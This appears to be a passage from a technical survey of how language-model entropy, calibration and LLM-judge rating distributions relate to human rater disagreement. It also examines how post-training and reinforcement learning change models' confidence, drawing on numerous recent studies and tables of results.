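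Some of the disagreement also came from the instructions. One task asked whether government documents from Cold War crises were mainly about an adversary's domestic politics. With a more detailed codebook, alpha among the three coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on the same texts. The coders also agreed more with most of the newer models. Because one coder had written the new codebook and all three had seen the texts before, some of the improvement may be due to practice. Still, rater disagreement depends on the instructions as well as the text, so a model's entropy can be expected to track it only if the model and the raters have the same instructions.

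### How much do small panels explain?

The correlations for emotions and entailment rest on five or fewer votes per item, which is a very noisy measure of disagreement. If 80% of all possible raters would choose one label and 20% another, the true entropy is 0.72 bits. Five raters drawn at random would be unanimous 33% of the time, split four to one 42% of the time and split three to two 26% of the time. Three raters would be unanimous 52% of the time, and twenty about 1% of the time.

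This affects EntCE directly. The average entropy of the five votes in this example is 0.55 bits, so a model that gives exactly 80/20 would have an average EntCE of 0.17 bits and seem too uncertain. ChaosNLI largely avoids the problem because it has 100 votes per item.

Chance differences between panels also change the ranking of the items, so even a model that perfectly tracked the true entropy would have a correlation below 1. A rough estimate of this effect assumes that each entailment item has two possible labels and that the true splits follow a Beta(½,½) distribution, in which lopsided splits are more common than even ones. Panels of five would then be unanimous on 49% of the items and have one dissenter on 27%, close to the actual figures of 47% and 30% for the caption items. Under these assumptions, the entropy of five votes has a correlation of about 0.69 with the true entropy.

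The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by this ceiling. Dividing 0.235 by 0.69 gives 0.34 for captions, and dividing 0.147 by 0.69 gives 0.21 for photographs. Small panels therefore hide a real part of the relation, but what they hide would not turn a weak relation into a strong one. (The calculation is only approximate, especially since the medians also include the correlations with raters' confidence.)

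For emotions, the fine-tuned classifier reached a correlation of 0.471 with the same noisy votes on the same comments, so the ceiling should be at least that high. This estimate requires no assumption about the true splits. With a ceiling of at least 0.471, the true correlation for the best of the four language models would be at most 0.235 / 0.471, or about 0.50. Noise in the votes cannot explain why even that model reached only half the classifier's correlation.

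The classifier gives an exact probability for every label, while the language models' distributions come from counting responses. This difference probably has little effect on the comparison, since ten responses at a temperature of 1 gave correlations of 0.20 to 0.21 and all 40 responses gave 0.20 to 0.24.

The other problem is more serious. Inoshita and colleagues describe drawing their 2,000 comments from GoEmotions as a whole, and the classifier was trained on the GoEmotions training set, so it may have seen many of the same comments and their labels. If so, it could have learned some of the chance variation in those particular panels, which no model could predict for a new comment. The 0.471 would then overstate both the ceiling and the benefit of fine-tuning. A test on comments the classifier had never seen, with a few dozen raters each, would show how much of the gap is real.

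## Rating scales and models used as judges

Emotion and entailment labels have no natural order, but many evaluations use ordered ratings, such as 1 to 5 points for the clarity of a summary. On this scale, two raters can disagree slightly, by choosing 3 and 4, or as much as possible, by choosing 1 and 5. Researchers often get these ratings from a language model, called an LLM judge, because human raters are slower and more expensive.

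### Reading a distribution from the score tokens

Suppose a prompt tells the judge to rate a summary from 1 to 5 and to output only the number. An evaluator who can see the token probabilities gets a rating distribution in three steps:

1. Take the probabilities of the five score tokens, say 0% for "1", 8% for "2", 24% for "3", 40% for "4" and 8% for "5". The other 20% belongs to tokens like "The" and "Score".
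2. Divide each by their total of 80%, which gives 0/10/30/50/10.
3. Summarise the result. The mode, or most likely score, is 4. The mean is 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.6. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.64, and the entropy is 1.69 bits.

Without the second step, the mean would be 2.88, because the 20% chance of starting with another word would count as a score of zero. On ten-point scales, some models also write "10" as the two tokens "1" and "0", so the probability of "1" covers both the lowest score and the highest.

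The method also needs a judge that outputs only a rating when instructed to. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method failed completely with Prometheus, a model trained specifically for judging, because Prometheus did not follow that instruction. The probabilities the method uses are also often unavailable. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Claude models have never provided them and Gemini stopped doing so with version 3.1 Pro, so of the three families, only GPT has recent models that work with the method.

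### Entropy ignores the order of the scale

Here are four rating distributions on a scale from 1 to 5. The last column is explained below.

| Probability of 1/2/3/4/5 (%) | Mean | Entropy (bits) | Variance | Sum over cut points (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0/0/100/0/0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50/0/0/0/50 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 0/0/50/50/0 | 3.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 10/20/40/20/10 | 3 | 2.12 | 1.2 | 2.70 |

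Every rater would call one of the top two items average, while half would give the other the lowest score and half the highest. Both items have the same mean, so an evaluator who reports only the mean cannot tell them apart.

Entropy does tell them apart, but it gives the 1-or-5 item the same value as the 3-or-4 item because it doesn't depend on which options have which probabilities. Variance is 16 times as high for the 1-or-5 item. The two measures can rank items in opposite orders. The 10/20/40/20/10 item has more than twice the entropy of the 1-or-5 item but less than a third of its variance.

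*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) therefore uses variance for scales, although entropy is common for unordered labels. The paper also looks separately for opposing views among the raters, which is sensible because variance can miss them. If 75% of raters choose 3 and the rest divide evenly between 1 and 5, the variance is 1. It is also 1 if half choose 2 and half choose 4, although only the second group has two camps and no middle.

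Variance also assumes that neighbouring points are equally far apart, which is doubtful if raters reserve 5 for exceptional work. Haas and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction*, propose reducing the scale to yes/no questions: is the rating above 1, above 2, above 3, above 4? The last column of the table is the sum of the entropies of the four answers. The 1-or-5 item is split evenly at all four cut points and the 3-or-4 item at only one. The sum avoids squaring distances but still counts every cut point equally. In tests of small conventional models on 23 tabular datasets, their measures detected errors better than ordinary entropy or variance did.

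Haas and Hüllermeier also describe a problem with training a model to minimise the distance between its rating and the true one. If three ordered labels are equally likely, the model does best by putting all its probability on the middle label. A judge trained this way could therefore have zero entropy on an item that divides people evenly. Training with cross-entropy avoids this problem because the best prediction is then the true distribution.

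### Does the distribution give a better score?

Two claims about a model's rating distribution are easy to confuse. One is that using the whole distribution gives a more accurate score than using the most likely rating. The other is that the spread of the distribution predicts how much human raters will disagree.

There is good evidence that the mean of a judge's distribution over scores works better than the mode. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found this whether the judge assessed responses singly, in pairs or in lists. One reason is that the mode discards small differences. If a judge splits its probability 55/45 between 4 and 5 for one response and 55/45 between 4 and 3 for another, both modes are 4, but the means are 4.45 and 3.55.

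Girrbach and colleagues measured how often such ties occur. They had 12 judges rate the two responses in each pair separately, then checked whether the response that GPT-4 preferred got the higher rating. On a five-point scale, Llama 3 70B rated the preferred response higher in 50.1% of pairs, equal in 42.5%, and lower in 7.4%. InternLM2.5 20B gave equal ratings in 69% of pairs. With a ten-point scale, Llama's ties fell to 27% of pairs, but the share in which it rated the preferred response lower rose to 11.7%.

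Across several benchmarks of paired responses, the probability-weighted mean was about as accurate as a written ten-point rating or better, raising average accuracy by up to 5 percentage points. The gain is smaller when judges have to match a quality rating. For the strongest judges, both methods correlated with the reference ratings at around 0.6. Most of the benefit seems to come from breaking ties.

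Wang, Zhang and Choi also found that having the judge write out its reasoning first narrows the distribution. For example, if the reasoning ends with "overall, a good summary with one small error", a 4 is nearly certain, so the mean is close to the mode and adds little information. Much of the judge's uncertainty may then lie in which reasoning it writes, and the score tokens after a single piece of reasoning don't show that.

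A judge's mean ratings can track summary quality well even if the spread of its ratings doesn't reflect human disagreement. For example, its distribution could move up the scale for better summaries but always keep the same shape, in which case its spread would give no information about individual items. A judge could also rate every summary a point too high and still have a spread that tracked disagreement perfectly.

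### Does the spread predict disagreement between raters?

The most direct test is in an appendix to the same paper, where Wang, Zhang and Choi correlated the standard deviation of the human ratings with that of the judge's distribution.

On 961 items from MT-Bench, where people choose the better of two chatbot responses, the correlation was weak in every setting except one, where there was none. Even the spread of scores given to each response separately helped somewhat to predict whether people would disagree about which was better. On 1,000 HelpSteer2 responses that several people had rated from 0 to 4 on five qualities, the correlation was weak for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and absent for complexity and verbosity.

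The judge rated all five qualities in a single output, so the researchers suspected that its earlier scores had made it too certain about the later ones. But the average spread was similar for all five, which counts against that explanation.

Even the weak correlations may overstate the relation, because the mean rating limits how much the ratings can vary. On a scale from 0 to 4, the standard deviation can reach 2 when the mean is 2, but only 0.87 when the mean is 3.8. If people and the judge both rate an excellent response close to 4, both standard deviations have to be small. The two could therefore correlate just because the judge also gives excellent responses high ratings, much as differences in the number of options can produce a correlation on survey questions. Comparing responses with similar mean ratings would help to rule this out.

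Human ratings are also noisy, and not only because there are few raters. Lail separates the variance of human ratings into disagreement between people and inconsistency within each person, who might give the same response a 3 today and a 4 tomorrow. If the ratings of an item have a variance of 1 and one person's repeated ratings would have a variance of 0.4, only 0.6 is real disagreement. A dataset with one rating per person for each item can't separate the two. This weakens the observed correlation, and the true one could be higher or lower than the tests suggest.

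These results are similar to those for unordered labels, where entropy also correlated only weakly with rater disagreement on emotions and entailment. An ordered scale and a better measure of spread do not seem to have made much difference, although none of these tests compared entropy and variance on the same judge and raters.

### Consistent judges and inconsistent ones

Girrbach and colleagues also asked for each rating ten times, at a temperature of 0.7. The most stable judges gave their most frequent score 70% to 80% of the time. The least stable, including Llama 3 8B, did so only 40% to 50% of the time. Girrbach and colleagues treat this instability as a flaw, which it is for anyone who needs a single reliable score.

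Inconsistency is less clearly a flaw when the goal is to predict disagreement. A judge that gives a score a 60% chance will produce it in about 60% of samples, so its inconsistency reflects the spread of its distribution. If people split 60/40 between 3 and 4, a judge that reproduced their split would have to be inconsistent. To predict disagreement, the judge must be more inconsistent on the items that divide people, but this experiment couldn't test that because it had no repeated human ratings.

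The paper also describes judges as "poorly calibrated", meaning that their scores bunch near the top of the scale. Qwen2.5 70B and the specialised judge Selene-1 70B gave even the responses labelled as worse average scores between 7 and 8 out of 10. This bunching limits how much the scores can spread, though it is not miscalibration in the usual sense.

Consistent ratings aren't necessarily accurate either. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) used two small judge models to rate 300 responses from 0 to 100, three times each, and compared their ratings with those of nine human raters. The responses came from a version of GPT-2 with only 124 million parameters.

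| Judge | Same score all three times | Correlation with people | Average error (points) | Average overrating (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97.3% | 0.275 | 27.7 | 23.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.3% | 0.340 | 18.6 | 9.5 |

Entropy over Llama's three scores would be zero for 292 of the 300 responses, so it could not have been used to detect the average error of almost 28 points. Models make similar confident errors on trivia questions.

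Human disagreement cannot explain the judges' errors. The average correlation between pairs of the nine raters was 0.967, which is remarkably high for ratings of open-ended text, perhaps because most of the responses from such a small model were obviously bad. The judges' low spread therefore fits the disagreement reading quite well, but given their errors, it fits the uncertainty reading badly. Because the raters disagreed so little, the study can't show whether the judges' spread would have increased on more divisive responses.

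Llama 3 8B was among the least consistent judges in one of the two studies and almost perfectly consistent in the other. The studies used different prompts, scales and responses, and Tiwari's rubric described what each 20-point range meant. Consistency evidently depends on the set-up as well as the model, so the spread of a judge's scores in one evaluation does not reliably predict the spread in another.

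### Panels of judges

Researchers often deal with unreliable judges by asking several models and taking a majority vote. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) tested whether entropy indicates when the vote is wrong. They had panels of 5 to 17 models choose between two options on each item, and compared several scores for ranking the panels' decisions by risk.

Vote entropy is the entropy of the panel's votes. Predictive entropy first averages the judges' probabilities and then takes the entropy. If every judge gives option A a probability of 55%, they all vote for A and vote entropy is zero, but predictive entropy is 0.99 bits. The researchers' own score, SCUR, combines three signals: the panel's uncertainty, the mismatch between each judge's probability and what the other judges would lead one to expect, and, where the data allow it, how much the probabilities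 change when the options swap places or the instructions change. These are the AUROCs for detecting wrong decisions:

| Benchmark | Panel's error rate | Vote entropy | Predictive entropy | SCUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 23% | 0.744 | 0.787 | 0.794 |
| HaluEval (false statements) | 19% | 0.667 | 0.728 | 0.732 |
| Chatbot Arena (human preferences) | 34% | 0.625 | 0.674 | 0.696 |
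| LLMBar (following instructions) | 37% | 0.585 | 0.623 | 0.654 |
| LLMEval² (mixed) | 21% | 0.523 | 0.553 | 0.632 |

Predictive entropy was better than vote entropy on every benchmark, so the judges' probabilities contain information missing from their votes. Accepting only the half of MMLU decisions with the lowest predictive entropy would reduce the error rate from 23% to 7.9%. Using SCUR instead would reduce it to 6.2%. SCUR's lead in AUROC is small on the three large benchmarks, and the LLMEval² results come from test sets of only 40 items.

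Unanimous errors are again hard to detect. On one Chatbot Arena item, every judge chose the response that the human had not preferred, so vote entropy was zero. SCUR still ranked the item as very risky because the judges' probabilities changed unusually much when the two responses swapped places. On items where at least 80% of the judges agreed, SCUR had the highest average AUROC on all five benchmarks. Checking whether a decision stays the same after an irrelevant change can thus reveal some errors that entropy under a single prompt misses.

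Judges may agree because they share training data and habits. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports that, on subjective criteria, judges' scores are more compressed than people's and judges agree with one another more than with people. It attributes this to a single direction along which most of the judges' scores vary together. If people differ in several independent ways, for example because some care about style and others about detail, judges that vary in only one way cannot reproduce those differences. Judges that vary in several independent ways may also fail to reproduce them, because their variation can be unrelated to people's opinions.

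This is consistent with Nakamura and colleagues' finding that their 13 models disagreed more on the texts on which the human coders disagreed. A panel of models can show roughly where people will disagree, even if it understates how much and misses their reasons.

### Written confidence when raters disagree

For judges without token probabilities, Hsiao tested using the judge's stated confidence. The judge answers a true-or-false question, such as whether a summary captures the important content, and gives a confidence from 0 to 100, which the evaluator turns into a score. In the best version of the prompt, Hsiao also warned the judge that it had been overconfident in the past and told it to argue for both answers before deciding.

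One of the datasets, SummEval, has expert ratings of summaries on three qualities. The experts agreed most on whether a summary was faithful to its source (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.80), less on coherence (0.55), and least on relevance (0.40). Hsiao measured how closely 16 models' scores followed the experts' ranking of the summaries, and how fast this match weakened as the experts' agreement fell.

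As expert agreement fell, the match weakened more slowly with the warning and the two-sided argument than with an ordinary confidence prompt. The slope was lower by 0.143, so rank correlation fell by about 0.06 less when alpha went from 0.80 to 0.40. A similar but smaller effect appeared on 800 HelpSteer2 responses. Written confidence was also less sensitive to expert disagreement than G-Eval, an established method that uses the mean of the rating distribution, on recent GPT models but not on older ones.

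This is evidence about the accuracy of the score, not about whether a judge's uncertainty reflects disagreement. A flatter slope is also ambiguous, since a judge can get one by doing better on relevance or worse on faithfulness. Some weakening is unavoidable because the average of widely differing ratings is a less reliable target.

The new prompt, which includes a fixed statement that the judge has been overconfident, reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's calibration error on a set of factual checks from 8.9% to 3.8% and spread its confidence scores more evenly over the range. This is a useful improvement, but it also shows that a judge's written confidence depends partly on how the evaluator asks for it.

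### When the reference labels are contested

Most of these tests count a judge as wrong when it differs from a human label, but the label is less reliable on items people disagree about. An entropy score that only tracks this disagreement can therefore appear to detect the judge's mistakes.

A hypothetical judge always picks the option most people prefer. On half the items, everybody agrees and the judge has zero entropy. On the other half, people split 60/40 and the judge's output probabilities match that split, giving an entropy of 0.97 bits. The reference label is the majority vote of three randomly chosen raters. On the split items, those three will favour the less popular option 35% of the time, and the test will count the judge as wrong. The judge's entropy detects these supposed errors with an AUROC of 0.80, as high as semantic entropy achieves on trivia, even though the judge was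 never wrong about what most people prefer.

Label noise like this may affect the Chatbot Arena results, where the reference is a human preference. It is much less of a concern for MMLU, whose questions have an answer key, and predictive entropy did better there. Label noise therefore can't be the only reason entropy predicts judges' errors.

Contested labels also distort comparisons between model judges and people. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed three software datasets in which three to nine people had rated each item. Contested items were common in some of the datasets. In one, six people rated how well each of 400 commit messages (short notes describing a code change) explained the reason for the change. On half the messages, their ratings were at least two points apart on a scale from 0 to 4.

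On those contested messages, GPT-4's agreement with the median human rating was 0.63, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, while the raters' agreement with one another was 0.40. The gap doesn't mean that GPT-4 is a better judge than a person, because the median of six ratings is much steadier than any one of them. If three people give a response 1, 3 and 5, a judge that gives it a 3 matches the median exactly, while the people differ from each other by two to four points.

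He and colleagues remedy this with a matched human baseline. They leave out one rater at a time and compare that person with the median of the others, just as they compare the judge with the median. The human figure then rises from 0.40 to 0.57, and GPT-4's remaining lead of 0.06 is not statistically significant. For code readability, Mistral Large appears to lead by 0.28 to 0.23, but the same correction raises the human figure to 0.40. Mistral Large then trails, though that difference isn't significant either.

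The correction does not remove a selection effect. An item counts as contested because its raters disagreed, so each rater's score is likely to be far from the others on that item. The judge's scores are not used to select the items, so they don't have this disadvantage. To measure the effect, He and colleagues set aside one of the three raters of each code summary, called the summary contested if the other two disagreed, and scored the rater they had set aside as if that person were the judge.

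| Judge of contested code summaries | Lead over the matched baseline, Java | Lead over the matched baseline, Python |
|---|---|---|
| A held-out person | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.26 | 0.30 |

An ordinary rater thus appears to outperform people by a wider margin than GPT-4-turbo does. Across all items, contested or not, the best judge from each original study scored below the matched baseline on every criterion. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 showed no consistent improvement.

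He and colleagues did not measure entropy, but a held-out person would be a useful control in studies that do. If a judge's entropy predicted that person's disagreements with the panel as accurately as it predicted the judge's own, it would probably reflect contested or difficult items rather than gaps in the judge's knowledge.

They also propose a single score for ranking judges. It compares the judge with individual raters and gives more weight to items on which people agree more closely. An item that three people rated 1, 3 and 5 gets no weight, and the contested half of the commit messages gets 17% of the total weight. The score is suitable for testing whether a judge can replace a rater on clear cases, but a high score is little help in deciding whether to trust the judge's spread on items that divide people.

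## How post-training and step-by-step reasoning change entropy

Most models used as judges or annotators are post-trained. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and post-training turns it into an assistant. The two stages reward different output distributions, so post-training can greatly change a model's entropy on a question even if its knowledge relevant to the question stays the same.

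### What each kind of training rewards

Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, which pushes a model's predictions towards the true split between continuations. If passages like the dog item continue with "neutral" 60% of the time and "entailment" 40% of the time, a model's average loss is 0.97 bits if it predicts 60/40 and 1.42 bits if it predicts 90/10.

Training on rewards instead pushes the model towards the answer with the highest average reward. If the model gets a point whenever a randomly chosen rater agrees with it, and it answers "neutral" with probability $q$, its average reward is $0.6q + 0.4(1-q)$. This is highest at $q = 1$, so the model maximizes its reward by always giving the majority's answer, regardless of what it has learned about the minority.

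Preference training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which softens this effect. If $\pi_0$ is the starting distribution, $r(y)$ the reward for answer $y$ and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the best distribution is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

With average rewards of 0.6 and 0.4 and a $\beta$ of 0.1, a 60/40 split becomes 92/8, and entropy falls from 0.97 to 0.41 bits. In a base model, an entropy of 0.41 bits would be a sign that about one text in twelve takes the minority view, but here 40% do. No fixed conversion can recover the original entropy, because the shift depends on the reward gap, which varies by question.

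### Why base models tend to be calibrated

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested whether base models are calibrated about whole answers as well as single tokens. They sampled 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and grouped them by meaning, as in semantic entropy. They treated the largest group as the model's prediction and its share of the samples as the model's confidence. A semantically calibrated model is right on, for example, 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%.

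Pretraining doesn't ask for this directly. The proposed explanation has three steps:

1. Suppose a model has 70% confidence on a set of questions but gets only 60% right. Multiplying the probability of every answer in the largest group by 6/7, and that of all other answers by 4/3, would lower its average loss by 0.033 bits per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss.
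2. Pretraining finds any such improvement that is easy for the model to learn.
3. The adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict, before it writes anything, how likely its answer is to fall into each group. To give "Paris" less often, for instance, it has to lower the probability of openings like "It's" according to how often they lead to "Paris".

Only the first step has a full proof. The second is an assumption. The third has a proof that a small circuit could represent the adjustment, but no proof that training would find it.

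The theory also predicts when calibration might fail. Preference and reward training do not minimise log loss, so the first step no longer applies. The third step can fail with step-by-step reasoning, because a model often can't predict its final answer to a hard problem until it has worked through it. Calibration also requires questions that resemble the training text, so Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

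They ran more than 650 tests on two sets of trivia questions and two of mathematics problems, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered immediately, whether in a word or a full sentence. Models with fewer than a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as much more accurate ones. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident.

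A comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B suggests that the cause is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses in which one is preferred. The base model and a version with supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example responses with the same log loss as pretraining, were both fairly well calibrated. A third version, with both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, was much worse calibrated.

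Writing out their reasoning made base models underconfident on school mathematics, because their most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples. If five of ten samples give the right answer and the other five each give a different wrong one, the entropy is 2.16 bits even though the most common answer is correct. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on these problems, but overconfident on harder, competition-level ones.

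Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the third step more directly. They trained small add-on modules for Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, how the model's own answers would be distributed. Models tended to be better calibrated when the module's predictions were more accurate. Scoring these predictions requires no answer key, because they are compared with the model's own answers.

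These results are good evidence for the uncertainty reading in base models that answer immediately.

### Base and post-trained versions of the same model

Post-trained models normally receive prompts in a chat format, which could itself affect calibration. To separate the effect of the format from that of post-training, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested post-trained models with and without the chat format. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU and measured calibration over the probabilities of all four options. All figures are percentages, and accuracy is for the plain prompt.

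| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, post-trained | Calibration error, post-trained with chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 68.8 | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0 | 78.6 | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7 | 69.8 | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4 | 82.1 | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5 | 57.0 | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
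| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0 | 74.4 | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

On average, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and calibration error by 13.1. The chat format added another 2.7 points of calibration error, so most of the increase comes from the training. The effect on calibration ranged from about 2 points for the larger Llama model to 32 for the smaller Gemma model. In each family, calibration worsened more in the smaller model.

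Calibration can get worse without ranking getting worse. In Tomov and colleagues' tests on TriviaQA, semantic entropy ranked questions less well after post-training for the Gemma and Qwen models, but slightly better for Llama. A threshold chosen for a base model is therefore unlikely to suit the post-trained version, even if entropy still ranks the questions well.

Asking for confidence directly didn't remove the problem. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave post-trained models a question and a proposed answer, placing the answer either in the user's message or in the model's earlier reply. On average, the models assigned "true" a probability 15.8 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as their own. The answers were identical, so the difference cannot come from knowledge of the subject. Presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for confidence improved calibration without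 retraining.

Users of commercial models usually have to measure these effects themselves. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that none of them included calibration results. The earlier GPT-4 report had included some.

### When ten samples give one answer

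An overconfident model may give the same answer in every sample, which leaves entropy at zero. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) measured how often this happens. Each model answered 200 TruthfulQA questions ten times each at a temperature of 1. Liu grouped answers that shared enough two-character sequences and counted the questions for which all ten answers fell into one group.

| Model and training | Questions with a single group | Average number of groups |
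|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| + supervised fine-tuning | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| + DPO (Zephyr) | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| + supervised fine-tuning | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| + DPO and reinforcement learning (Tülu 3) | 0.5% | 9.31 |

The rise from 1.0% to 28.5% in Qwen3 14B was much larger than the effects of the other recipes. Liu attributes the loss of diversity mainly to DPO, but the evidence for this is thin. In the Zephyr series, the number of single-group questions rose from three to eight out of 200 with DPO, but the average number of groups fell about as much during supervised fine-tuning. In the Tülu series, the average rose again after the final stage. Qwen3 14B has no public version from between the two stages, so its large loss of diversity could have come from either.

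The share of questions whose answers all fall into one group also depends on the grouping method. The 28.5% figure comes from grouping answers by shared character sequences, so it reflects similar wording as much as similar content. "It is harmful" and "It is harmless" overlap enough to count as equivalent, while two paraphrases of one answer may not. When Liu grouped the same Qwen answers by whether they implied each other, only 6% to 9% of questions had a single group. Grouping by the similarity of embeddings, vectors that represent meaning, gave 79% on the full set of 790 questions.

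Answer length also had a strong effect. The main tests cut answers off at 40 tokens. On a subset of 50 questions, raising the limit to 200 tokens reduced the share of questions with a single group of answers from 32% to 8%. Part of that drop is mechanical, because longer answers have more room to differ in wording.

### Why token entropy kept some signal

For 40% of the 790 questions, all of the post-trained Qwen model's answers fell into a single group. Entropy over the groups is zero for each of these questions, so its AUROC for detecting wrong answers among them is exactly 0.5. Average token entropy had an AUROC of 0.60 on the same questions.

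Ten samples give only a rough estimate of the model's probabilities. Suppose an answer depends on one word, and the model gives that word a probability of 97%. All ten samples will contain the word 74% of the time. If its probability were 99.99%, all ten would almost always contain it. The samples therefore often look the same in both cases, although token entropy at that word is 0.19 bits in the first and almost zero in the second. The overlap rule can also put answers with opposite meanings in one group.

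Liu also measured token entropy at each stage of the Zephyr series. It averaged 1.18 nats for the base model, 1.06 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.78 after DPO, about two thirds of the base model's value. Liu argues, plausibly but without testing it, that post-training cannot remove all of this entropy without making the text worse.

The remaining signal is weak. Across all 790 questions, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.55 for entropy over groups of sampled answers. With answers of up to 200 tokens from a post-trained Mistral model, entropy over groups reached 0.63 to 0.64, so sampling still provided some signal. On school mathematics, token entropy did better, at 0.72, but response length alone reached 0.85, and adding entropy to length gave almost no improvement.

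### Entropy collapse under reinforcement learning

Much of the training behind recent reasoning models uses verifiable rewards, where a program checks the final answer to a mathematics or coding problem. Entropy often falls to a very low level during this training, which is called entropy collapse. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, studied this collapse in Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

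Jin and colleagues studied GRPO, a training method that samples several solutions to each problem. It raises the probabilities of tokens in solutions whose reward is above the group's average and lowers those in the rest. The researchers found, both mathematically and in experiments, that the above-average solutions cause most of the collapse in entropy. A successful approach that is already common appears in more of the samples, so training reinforces it more often.

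The method also limits how far an update can move a token's probability, which affects rare tokens most. If the relative increase is capped at 20%, a token at 1% can rise to only 1.2%, while one at 50% can rise to 60%. Raising the cap to 28% prevented the collapse and increased entropy. Training on less varied problems made the collapse worse.

Before training, the model generally gave higher probabilities to the tokens of correct solutions than to those of incorrect ones. Training raised both probabilities and narrowed the gap between them, so the model became more confident, but its confidence became a weaker sign of correctness. Adding a reward for low entropy strengthened both effects, while adding a reward for high entropy weakened them.

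Performance could improve without this change in entropy. Jin and colleagues also adjusted the entropy reward during training to keep entropy near its starting level. Accuracy on a set of competition problems kept rising and ended above that of the model trained without the adjustment. They tested only one model, which was already specialised in mathematics, so the size of these effects may differ in other models.

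Even within that model, a prompt's entropy was only weakly related to the accuracy of the responses. Entropy predicted performance no more reliably when compared across different points in training. The correlation between entropy and average accuracy ranged from −0.89 on coding problems to 0.63 on following instructions.

### Reasoning and rater disagreement

Reasoning could help a model predict disagreement by letting it consider how different people might read a text. But it can also lead the model to settle on one answer, as with models used as judges, whose score distributions narrow after written reasoning. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* tested this on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot responses. It compared models from the DeepSeek-R1 series, which were trained with verifiable rewards to reason, with ordinary post-trained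 models built on the same base models. The ordinary models answered both with and without written reasoning.

The main results use written estimates, not output entropy. Each estimate gives the share of annotators who would choose a label. These estimates tracked the variance of human labels better than repeated sampling did in 95% of 120 matched comparisons. In repeated sampling, however, the task was to predict the most likely human label. A model that could reliably predict the majority label would give it every time, however divided people were.

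Reasoning-trained models came closer to the human split than their ordinary counterparts in 62% of comparisons on randomly chosen items, but in only 18% on items where the minority had between a third and a half of the votes. Written reasoning helped ordinary models in about 70% of comparisons on both kinds of item. Forcing the reasoning-trained models to reason for longer brought little reliable improvement.

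The results are less dramatic when averaged over the five datasets. The first two columns of figures show the correlation between predicted and actual variance on random items, and the last two show the average error in the predicted share on contested items, in percentage points.

| Model | Correlation, no examples in prompt | Correlation, with examples | Error, no examples | Error, with examples |
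|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, immediate answer | 0.22 | 0.19 | 26 | 24 |
| Ordinary, written reasoning | 0.24 | 0.23 | 21 | 24 |
| Reasoning-trained | 0.24 | 0.24 | 25 | 26 |

Reasoning made little difference to how well models ranked items by disagreement. On the contested items, every average in the table is worse than a constant guess of 50%, which could never be off by more than 17 points. Models may therefore need to do little more than avoid extreme numbers to do well on these items. That would also explain why the reasoning-trained models did badly on them but not on random items, where people more often agree.

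The paper offers another explanation, based on 40 items for which the reasoning-trained DeepSeek-R1 and its ordinary counterpart gave different predictions. In 85% of them, DeepSeek-R1's prediction relied on the assumption that everybody would apply the annotation guidelines the same way, while the ordinary model's prediction took people's different backgrounds into account. Training on problems with one right answer might encourage that assumption, though the sample is small.

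The paper contrasts its results with work by Yoon and colleagues, who found that reasoning-trained models state their confidence in their own answers more accurately. Both results can be true, because a model's confidence can match how often it is right without reflecting how many people disagree.

### Training confidence towards a target

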